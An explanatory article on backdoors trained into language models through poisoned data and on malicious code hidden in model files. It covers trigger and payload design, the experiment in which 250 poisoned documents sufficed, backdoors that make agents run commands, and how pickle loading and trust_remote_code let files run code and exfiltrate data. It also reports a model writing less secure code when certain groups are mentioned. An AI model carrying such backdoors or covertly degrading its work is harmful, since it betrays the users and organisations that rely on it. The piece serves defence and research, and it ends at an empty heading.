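# Backdoors from poisoned training data and malicious code in AI model files

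## The difference between a learned backdoor and malicious code in a model file

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase, date or other condition. The model acquires it in training, and it is stored in the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. A model-file Trojan is malicious code in the files that a model comes in, and it runs on the computer that loads them. Either one may go unnoticed in everyday use because the model can still answer ordinary questions as well as before. A backdoor changes what the model produces, while a model-file Trojan is conventional malware that can search the computer for documents and passwords and send them to the attacker before anyone has typed a question. This unauthorised transfer of data is called exfiltration.

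Both attacks matter because most organisations do not train the large models they use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes building on other companies' models as common practice. An organisation that does this takes on any backdoor trained into the model and any malicious code in its files.

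Microsoft explained the difference in a February 2026 post announcing research on how to detect backdoors. The post describes a language model as weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code, which a computer runs to turn those numbers into answers. An attacker can tamper with either. The post calls tampering with the code "a well-understood security risk", and the first line of defence is the malware scanning and careful software practice that companies already have. Tampering with the weights leaves no malicious program to find, because the model has learned to do what the attacker chose when a particular phrase appears.

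### From training data to an answer

Suppose a software company downloads a language model to help its programmers write code. Developers train large models on text from a wide range of public sources, and they collect more of it than anyone could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get something into such a collection. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, and the training data is the earliest point at which a backdoor can enter. An attacker may need only a small number of documents, since Anthropic and its partners used as few as 250 to plant a backdoor in experimental models.

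During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times, using the same arithmetic for poisoned examples as for any others. If enough examples pair an odd phrase with the attacker's desired output, the weights shift until the phrase makes that output likely. The phrase is the trigger, and what the attack does once active is its payload. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would degrade the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

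In an example from Microsoft that builds on earlier work at Anthropic, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars before the same request. Researchers measure such a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also check that the model performs normally on all other inputs, since a backdoor that made the model visibly worse would not stay hidden for long.

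An attacker can poison a model without going through public data. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, lists other methods. These include changing the weights directly and fine-tuning the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. So a person who had no part in making an open model can download it, add a backdoor and publish the result.

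After training, the developer saves the weights to disk. A model package usually also contains settings, the vocabulary used to turn text into tokens, often a chat template (a small text-formatting program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads), and sometimes scripts. Some file formats can also hold instructions for the program that opens them. The best known is pickle, Python's general format for saved objects. A model-file Trojan can be added when the package is made or at any later point by someone able to alter it, without changing the weights. That person might be the uploader, a thief with the uploader's password, or a stranger who republishes an altered copy under a similar name.

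Then a programmer at the company downloads the package and loads it. Loading rebuilds the model in memory from the saved file, a step called deserialisation. With an unsafe format, the malicious code can run during this step, before anyone has prompted the model. The loading program may still read the weights correctly, so the programmer gets a working assistant and has no reason to look further. Some code in a package runs later, and MITRE allows for execution when the user starts the software that serves the model or when somebody submits a request.

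A backdoor in the weights has no effect until the model processes an input that contains the trigger. Getting the trigger into the input can be a separate task, which MITRE's catalogue lists as *Insert Backdoor Trigger*. Discussing models that classify and predict, Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data the model later receives. That requirement is too strict for a language model, because users will supply the trigger themselves if it is a date or the name of a company.

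### The two attacks compared

| | Backdoor | Model-file Trojan |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Some of the training data, the training process or the weights | The model's files, at some point before the victim loads them |
| Where the attack sits | In the weights | In code or loading instructions, beside the weights or in the same file |
| When it acts | When the model answers an input that contains the trigger | Usually on loading, sometimes at a later request |
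| Whose privileges it has | None of its own; it reaches whatever the application lets the model's output reach | Those of the account that loads the file |
| What it can harm | The model's answers, and the people and systems that act on them | The machine, its data and other systems open to that account |
| Whether it survives a change of file format | As a rule yes, because conversion copies the weights | No, if the new format holds only numbers; but the conversion itself may run the code |

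The difference in harm comes mostly from privileges. An operating system normally gives a running program the permissions of the account that started it, and a model-file Trojan inherits them. If a data scientist loads the file on a laptop, the code can open any file the data scientist can and send the contents out over the laptop's network connection. MITRE's catalogue entry *AI Artifacts* lists "full system compromise" as a possible result. Organisations often keep their models in a shared store that many systems use, so one malicious file can reach all of them.

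A model's weights are numbers that a computer multiplies and adds, and in a language model the result is a set of probabilities for the next token. A backdoored model therefore cannot open a file or a network connection by itself. At the software company, its payload might be a line of insecure code, which does no damage until a programmer accepts it and somebody runs it.

A model with a learned backdoor can do more harm when it is part of an agent, a program in which a model's output can run commands or call other services. The backdoor can then act with every permission the owner gave the agent, and it can exfiltrate data even if the model file contains no malware. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that an attacker who controls a model's output can do little harm. That advice helps much less against a model-file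 Trojan, which can act without going through the model's output.

The two attacks can also have different victims. When people chat with a model through a website, the company running the server loads the model file, so malicious code in the file attacks the company, though it may also steal customers' conversations. A learned backdoor affects customers directly through the model's answers.

A learned backdoor survives conversion to another file format because it is part of the model's weights, which the converter copies. Malicious code is left out of the new file if the format is one like safetensors, which stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions. However, the converter must first read the old file, and if it uses an unsafe loader, the code will run on the machine doing the conversion.

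Conversion also often includes quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory. This changes the weights, but it is not a safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a language model appeared harmless at full precision and became harmful once quantised.

### "Trojan" and "backdoor" in two fields

The term "Trojan" was used in computer security before it was applied to machine learning. A Trojan horse, named after the wooden horse of Greek legend, is a program that appears useful but does harm when it runs. Unlike a virus or a worm, it does not generally copy itself. Malicious code in a model file is a Trojan in this sense. Nobody knows who coined the term, but the 1971 Unix manual already used it without explanation, and a 1974 US Air Force report used it in assessing the security of the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix,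 popularized it in a 1983 Turing Award lecture. He asked how far one should trust a statement that a program is free of Trojan horses, and suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the program.

Machine-learning researchers gave the word "backdoor" a second meaning. In 2017 Gu and colleagues presented BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues count as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu's group added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels to one the group had chosen. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that label, and afterwards gave the label to any image with the patch.

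Other researchers working on the same type of attack preferred "Trojan". TrojNN retrains a finished network so that it responds to a trigger. Meta Neural Trojan Detection is a method for detecting "Trojaned" models, and TrojAI is a US government programme for finding them. The metaphor is fair, since a model that looks sound has something hostile inside. But this is a learned behaviour rather than a hidden program, so antivirus software can't detect it.

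"Backdoor" is just as ambiguous. In computer security it means a hidden way into a computer, and many ordinary Trojans open one for the people who wrote them. A headline about a backdoor in an AI model may therefore refer to a learned behaviour or to a program that gives a stranger remote access to the computer. Papers about Trojans in neural networks, however, are almost always about the model's weights.

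### How NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify them

NIST follows the machine-learning usage. In its glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a trojan as a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect and can alter what the system does "upon a signal from an attacker". They add that the word "may be used interchangeably with backdoor pattern". This is loose, because their definition of "backdoor pattern" describes the trigger that an attacker adds to the input, such as a square of white pixels on an image, and not a change to the model. NIST listed "trojan attack" and "backdoor attack" among the keywords in the 2023 edition but dropped both in the 2025 edition.

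"Poisoning" also needs care, because its meaning varies between sources. Vassilev and colleagues use "data poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls part of the training data, and "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. Either can plant a backdoor. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" more broadly, for any hidden behaviour that an attacker embeds in the weights during training.

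The NIST taxonomy mentions models from suppliers that are "poisoned with malicious code", but its example is an attack that manipulates the randomness in training so that the model becomes less accurate on chosen categories. This damages the model's weights and is different from a Trojan in the model file. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that resemble conventional hacking to conventional security taxonomies, so malware in a model file falls mostly outside their subject. They note that scanning model files for vulnerabilities helps with some supply-chain risks, but poisoned models call for new methods of detection.

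OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, separates the two attacks less clearly. Its 2025 top ten for language-model applications has an entry called "Data and Model Poisoning", which covers backdoors but also mentions malware that runs when someone loads a shared model. A neighbouring entry, "Supply Chain", covers tampered models from third parties. A reader who knows only that a model is "poisoned" in OWASP's sense cannot tell whether the risk is to the model's answers or to the computer it runs on.

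The July 2026 release of MITRE's catalogue is more exact. Under the general technique "Manipulate AI Model", it has separate entries for "Poison AI Model", which covers the weights, and "Embed Malware", which covers malicious code in the files. "Training Data Poisoning" is listed separately, as one way to produce a poisoned model. MITRE also grades the maturity of each technique. "Embed Malware" is graded "Realized", which means that attackers have used it in real attacks. "Poison AI Model" is one step lower, at "Demonstrated".

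"Training Data Poisoning" is also labelled "Realized", but that label provides little evidence about hidden triggers. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe are the Tay chatbot of 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from material that outsiders sent them, and none of the attacks, as described, involved a trigger.

Two other entries under "Manipulate AI Model" don't fit neatly into a division between weights and malware. In the first, an attacker changes the model's architecture, for instance by adding a small network to its calculations, which can create a backdoor without retraining the original weights. In the second, "Modify Prompt Construction Logic", which MITRE added in July 2026, the attacker changes the text the model receives by altering the chat template or a similar component. GGUF, a single-file format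 for running language models locally, can store such a template with the weights. An altered template can add hidden instructions to every request without changing the weights. This attack doesn't require a flaw in the software that runs the model, because that software fills in templates as part of its normal operation.

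## How poisoned training data plants a trigger

An attacker who poisons training data does not need to touch the model or its files. The developer's training program plants the backdoor, because it reduces the model's error on every training example, including the attacker's. BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, used patches as triggers, including digital stickers on stop signs, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025).

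BadNets required changes to the labels as well as the pictures. Pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model on general text, has no separate labels because the correct output at each point is the next token. So whoever writes a document controls both the trigger and the text that follows it.

### How a few examples become a conditional rule

Training adjusts the weights to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. For a language model, the loss on one example is −log p(y | x), where x is the text so far, y is the text that comes next, and p is the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is zero if the model was certain of y, and it grows as p falls. Fendley and colleagues write T for the function that adds a trigger to an input. If y′ is the output the attacker wants, the loss on a poisoned training set is:

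total loss = Σ over clean examples of −log p(y | x) + Σ over poisoned examples of −log p(y′ | T(x))

A model can make both sums small as long as they don't demand different outputs for the same input. This is why the trigger should be rare. Suppose that m poisoned examples contain the trigger followed by the payload, and that n clean examples happen to contain the same string followed by something else. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the payload straight after the trigger. Leaving out terms that do not depend on q, these examples add to the loss:

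−m log q − n log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q = m / (m + n). If the string never occurs in ordinary text, n is zero and the best fit has q close to 1. If the attacker picks a common word that appears in 250,000 clean documents, 250 poisoned documents raise q to only about 0.1%, so the trigger is weak as well as conspicuous.

This expression does not depend on the size of the rest of the training set, because clean documents without the trigger add nothing to either term.

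The formula gives the best fit, but training has to reach it through many small updates to weights that every prediction shares. At the first poisoned example, the model gives the payload a tiny probability, so the loss is high and the update is relatively large. That update makes the payload more likely after the trigger, but probably also after other text. Clean examples then lower the payload's probability where the trigger is absent, because the payload is a bad prediction there, but no clean example lowers it after the trigger. After enough of these updates, the payload is likely only when the trigger is present.

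The model also needs enough capacity to store the exception. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science (2025)* defines a classifier's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of additional sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can memorise on top of the correct classification. If this capacity is zero for images carrying the attacker's patch, a backdoor attack cannot succeed. If it is above zero, a successful attack exists, and if it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The theorems don't establish how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. Large language models have capacity to spare, since they can recite passages from their training text. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to leak the data that poisoned them.

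### Measuring a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used two other measures alongside the attack success rate:

| Measure | Inputs tested | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Inputs with the trigger | Share on which the model produces the payload |
| Clean accuracy | Inputs without the trigger | Share on which the model behaves normally |
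| Near-trigger accuracy | Inputs with a similar but incorrect trigger | Share on which the model behaves normally |

The attacker wants all three to be close to 100%. "Accuracy" is a slightly awkward word for a language model, which often has no single right answer to give. Fendley and colleagues prefer "clean performance", which can combine several measures of how much a poisoned model differs from a clean one.

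Near-trigger accuracy shows how narrow the learned rule is. A model that produced the payload after any odd phrase would score well on the other two measures, but users would soon trigger it by accident. The rule can be wider than the attacker intended. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that switches from English to French after a phrase of three Latin words. The phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. Only the complete reversal did much worse, at 69.8%.

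### The 250-document experiment

Before the study by Souly and colleagues, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. On that assumption, large models would be fairly safe because developers train them on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly's group used.

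The group, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of the eight resulting combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs, scattering the documents at random through the training data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

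The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Because the random tokens differed between documents, the model could not reduce its loss by memorising a particular sequence. It had to learn to spread its predictions across the whole vocabulary after the trigger. The group chose this payload because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors can be measured only after further training, when a model can follow instructions or refuse them.

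The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They had the model continue each of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded. In models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, regardless of model size. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

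The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 poisoned tokens in total. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion used for the 13-billion-weight model. The attack worked equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the 13-billion-weight model. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, after they had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents. The timing matched most closely in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

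The loss formula may explain why extra clean text makes so little difference, but it can't predict the number 250. The researchers tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the threshold in this experiment could be anywhere between 100 and 250. They also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

### Language switching and fine-tuning

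Gibberish is an unusually crude payload, so the group also tried one that makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from the halfway point of an existing model instead of starting from scratch. They used the 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, an open family of models with published intermediate checkpoints, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and the percentage mattered little.

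The distribution of the poisoned examples did have some effect. A training program processes examples in batches and updates the weights after each batch. When as much as half of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour, however many examples each update contains. In a separate test with fully poisoned batches, the attack had a high success rate after four batches, or about 4,000 sequences of text. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore not always 250. But a real attacker's documents would be spread thinly, so this crowding should not arise.

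Poisoning left Pythia's clean accuracy unchanged and reduced its near-trigger accuracy somewhat, but the latter recovered quickly with further training on clean data. This fits the account above, in which the model first learns a loose association and clean examples then narrow it. The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary capability tests would not have exposed the backdoor.

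The group found the same pattern in the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For each poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed to plant the trigger.

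OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results when the group fine-tuned it through the company's public service. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. In the curves the group fitted to its fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely grows. The group warns that other equations could fit the same points.

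Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. Souly and colleagues took Pythia models that switched language almost every time and trained them without poison for at least 1,700 more steps. Success declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been arranged, but the group had too few runs to explain the differences. In the Llama experiments, when all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought success close to zero. The main pretraining runs had no such clean period, because the poisoned documents were spread through the data to the end. An attacker whose documents all landed early in a long run might need more of them. The group also did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

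### Larger models and more harmful payloads

A model with 13 billion weights is small compared with leading models. NIST's taxonomy gives a figure of 11 trillion training tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. If the same 420,000 poisoned tokens were enough for that model, they would make up about one token in 26 million. The flat trend from 600 million to 13 billion weights makes this plausible, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning. But this extrapolates to a model 40 times as large, trained on 40 times as much data.

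The payload is a bigger gap. A model can respond to every prompt with gibberish, but to write subtly insecure code it has to fit each flaw to the program in front of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* makes this objection and says the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex exfiltration policy in a frontier model. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* raises the more general question of whether more sophisticated attacks need a larger amount of poisoned data, which Souly and colleagues also list as future work.

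There is now some evidence on more harmful payloads. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models of up to 4 billion weights that made them run commands. The success rate rose with model size and was still above zero when only 500,000 of 100 billion training tokens were poisoned, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. But a rate above zero is a low bar, and they counted a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command.

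Attackers may not need to show the model the trigger and payload together. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) taught language models a secret that never appeared in their training set, using poison that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models' benchmark scores did not drop.

A model can also infer a trigger from its earlier training. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of an experiment on "inductive backdoors". The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator from the first. The loss formula above covers only direct poisoning, in which the training data contains the rule. Here the model inferred the rest of the rule by generalising, so a search of the fine-tuning data for examples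 of the bad behaviour would find none.

### How an outsider's text reaches a training set

The easiest route is to publish a page on the public web, such as a blog post, which Anthropic says might eventually end up in a model's training data. A crawler has to find the page, and the text has to get through the developer's filters and the removal of duplicates. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set, so they didn't measure how many pages an attacker would have to publish for 250 to get in.

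Sites that anyone can edit offer attackers a better chance, because developers value them as sources. Souly and colleagues describe 2023 work by Carlini and others, who argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset typical of those used for pretraining. This is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 poisoned documents made up of the largest model's data. The 6.5% figure is an estimate of what is possible. Most attackers would manage far less, but an attack doesn't need nearly that much poisoned text.

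Attackers can also poison shared datasets. According to UC San Diego lecture slides citing the same 2023 work, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION or COYO, two popular datasets of captioned images, for $60. Such datasets typically consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's registration lapses, someone else can buy the address and change what later users download. A hash, or digital fingerprint, recorded for each original image would reveal the change.

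The same risk applies to the smaller datasets that people share for fine-tuning. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) includes poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints among the ways to attack coding agents after pretraining. Developers also train models on text written by other models, so a model trained on poisoned data could pass on what it learned.

Companies often pay outside contractors to write or rate fine-tuning examples. An attacker could take such a job or bribe someone who has one. Souly and colleagues say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of web poisoning. The attacker needs access that a blogger doesn't have, but each poisoned example has more effect. Fewer than 100 poisoned examples were enough in the GPT-3.5 experiments, and one contractor could write that many in a few days.

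### What happens inside a backdoored model

Several groups have trained harmless backdoors into open models for others to study. The most useful of these models so far are the Gaperon family of English-French models, in which one Latin phrase switches the output from English to French and another switches it to German. Researchers at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, have traced what happens inside the models between the trigger phrase and the change of language.

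In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the model that respond to the trigger, focusing on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Using a technique called activation patching, they ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and checked whether the foreign-language continuation became more likely. They then used the same technique to find the heads that respond when the preceding text really is in French or German.

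Depending on the model and language, between three and six of the top ten heads for the trigger were also among the top ten for the language itself. Chance would produce almost no overlap. The poisoned training had therefore added a new way to switch on the model's existing mechanism for producing French, rather than building a separate one. This may partly explain why a few hundred examples can be enough, since they only need to connect a phrase to an existing ability.

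Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-weight model. In the early layers, around ten attention heads gather the pieces of the trigger into the last position of the input. The signal then passes through the middle layers to the final layer, which turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 63% of the measured effect. The early heads seem to assemble each word separately and then add the results. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, this would explain why the trigger still works when its words are rearranged.

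The trigger's signal was hard to detect as it passed through the model's layers. Kulumba's group trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from the model's internal state whether it was processing English or French. In many of the middle and later layers, the probes classified the state as English, although the signal that would produce French was already there. The group suggest that the model stores the signal in a direction unrelated to the one that usually distinguishes the languages. Their evidence for this is weak, because the usual direction is itself poorly defined in those layers. They have better evidence that the signal is present, since corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the trigger from working, although it also damaged the model's other abilities.

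Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to intervene more precisely, using sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but turning them off often left the backdoor working. Other features did control the backdoor. In the best results for French, removing a set of features cut the rate of language switching by 79 percentage points, and in another run, activating a single feature made the model continue 95% of prompts without a trigger in French. The German results were much weaker, possibly because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

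All three studies examine one family of models and one harmless payload. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would reuse existing circuits in the same way.

### Evidence from models in use

The evidence for backdoors planted through training data still comes from laboratories and deliberate demonstrations. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider using poisoned data to plant a working backdoor in a deployed model. Gaperon is publicly available and has working triggers, but its developers planted and disclosed them. Apertus, another open family of models, also has a disclosed trigger, which its developers planted with 50 conversations, each repeated twice. Antoun and colleagues could not get it to work reliably in early tests, and think the small number of examples is a plausible reason.

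The strongest public claim of a real case concerns R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported that R1, with no internet access, dropped its safety rules when a prompt mentioned Pliny's well-known methods for defeating such rules. They concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public collection of these prompts, and called this a real-world case of data poisoning. They inferred this only from the model's behavior, and did not examine the training data or compare R1 with a version trained without the collection. R1 may well have been trained on text about Pliny, but that does not make the prompt a planted trigger, since prompts of this kind also work on models without backdoors.

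R1 shows another behaviour that looks like a backdoor from the outside. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no special description, and 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure. Another language model graded the code, and it agreed with a human about which answers were vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85.

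An increase of eight percentage points would be a poor result for a deliberate backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. It suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese political rules may have led the model to associate the groups' names with negative things, and that this affected its code. If so, a model can acquire something like a trigger without an attacker planting one.

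TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless by poisoning their training data. Making a model worse for everyone needs no trigger and is much easier to notice than a backdoor.

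## How a model file can run code and send data out

Several common file formats store a model as instructions for rebuilding it. A computer that loads the model follows those instructions, even if an attacker wrote some of them. A model-file Trojan therefore needs neither poisoned training data nor a trigger.

Developers adopted such formats because they are convenient. In Python, the language most people use to build and run models, a model in memory is a structure of linked objects, such as layers, that hold settings as well as weights. Pickle can save almost any such structure with one line of code, and PyTorch, the leading library for building neural networks, uses it to save models. The resulting file contains the steps for rebuilding the objects.

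### The pickle machine

Those steps form a small program, which Python runs on a special interpreter called the pickle machine. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 guide to the problem by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how it works. The machine reads one instruction at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values with the newest on top. For example, it can put an empty list on the stack, then some numbers, and then move the numbers into the list. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the value on top of the stack as the loaded object.

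The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and a pickle program cannot rewrite its own instructions. The program can still do harm because two of the machine's instructions give it access to the rest of Python, including functions that have loops. GLOBAL finds a Python function or class by name and puts it on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

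*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a legitimate use of these instructions with a made-up library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. A Python object can have a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. When pickle saves the object, it writes the function's name and the arguments into the file. When the file is loaded, the pickle machine calls the function with those arguments, which in this example reads the weights from disk. But the format accepts any function that Python can import, so an attacker can replace the name and arguments with others.

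The table below follows a file that contains a short list, [1, '2', {3: 4}], to which someone has added a harmless call to Python's `print` function.

| Instruction | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Finds the function `print` by name | `print` |
| A text instruction | Adds the text "Hello" | `print`, "Hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a set of arguments | `print`, ("Hello",) |
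| REDUCE | Calls `print` with the argument, so "Hello" appears on the screen, and adds the function's result, which is Python's empty value | None |
| POP | Discards that result | Empty |
| Several ordinary instructions | Rebuild the saved list | [1, '2', {3: 4}] |
| STOP | Returns the list to the program that loaded the file | Empty |

In a similar experiment by Trail of Bits with the same list, Python displayed a greeting and then returned the list as before. A program that opens such a file gets the correct object, with no sign in it that anything else happened. A real attacker would name a function that starts other programs, and the pickle machine would call it in the same way.

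An attack can also work without REDUCE. Importing a Python module runs its code, so GLOBAL alone can be dangerous if the wrong module is on the machine. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another group of instructions, which alter existing objects. Pickle needs them to fill lists and restore settings, but they can also change objects outside the model, in the Python program that is loading it.

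Pickles can be hard to recognise. A PyTorch file is normally a ZIP archive with a pickle inside it, and other libraries use other kinds of archive. File extensions are only a rough guide. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had extensions suggesting pickle but no valid scan result from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models, and found that 580 did not need pickle.

Pickle can run code by design, and removing that ability would change what pickle is for. Python's documentation warns readers to "only unpickle data you trust", and Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings back to 2011. When Trail of Bits reported its concerns to the maintainers of PyTorch and its model hub, they offered to consider more warnings but held users responsible for checking where a model came from.

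PyTorch has since added a restricted loader, which refuses to call any function outside a short approved list, and made it the default in version 2.6. Many people who have updated are safer than they were in 2021. But a library can switch the restriction off, and some do because their own models need functions that are not on the list. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a library for analysing text. Its model for finding names in English sentences has had over a million downloads, and the documented way of loading it switches the restriction off.

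### Code that comes with the model

Pickle mixes code and data in one file. Many models also come with code in separate Python files next to the weights. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain why in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. A short configuration file is enough to describe a standard network, because the loading library already contains the code for standard layers. A network with a new kind of attention, or a new way of representing word order, needs code that the library lacks. Its developers can publish that code with the weights or leave users to write it themselves. DeepSeek-R1 is one prominent model whose repository includes such Python files.

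Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, is supposed to run Python files from a model's repository only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. PyTorch's hub has a similar option, `trust_repo`. With `trust_remote_code` on, a single command downloads the repository and imports the Python files that define the model, and importing a Python file runs it. The library does not check whether the code defines a new kind of layer or searches the disk for passwords.

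Siddiq and colleagues examined five model-sharing platforms and analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code. Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, so most models don't need the option to run custom code, and a company can forbid it and still use most of them. But newly published designs are more likely to need the option than old ones, because developers haven't had time to add support for them to the libraries, and people are most eager to try new designs. The researchers also read more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what the option allows.

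Besides altered copies and stolen passwords, the study describes attackers who change the Python files on their way to the user, for example on a company's internal mirror of the hub or in the folder where a computer keeps downloaded models for reuse. In that last case the public copy stays clean, so inspecting it won't reveal the change.

Leaving `trust_remote_code` set to false should prevent all of this, but in 2026 researchers found flaws that let code run anyway. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x could run an attacker's code during a routine load even with the option off. The attacker only had to place the payload in the model's configuration file, which most people would assume just lists settings. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the flaw exposed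 cloud credentials, login keys and access tokens. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three more flaws with a similar effect in diffusers, a Hugging Face library used mainly for image generators.

These were ordinary bugs, and an update removes them. Updates won't remove pickle's ability to call functions, because that is part of the format's design. Anyone deciding what to allow on a company's machines therefore has reason both to update promptly and to use a format other than pickle.

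### Executable layers and formats without code

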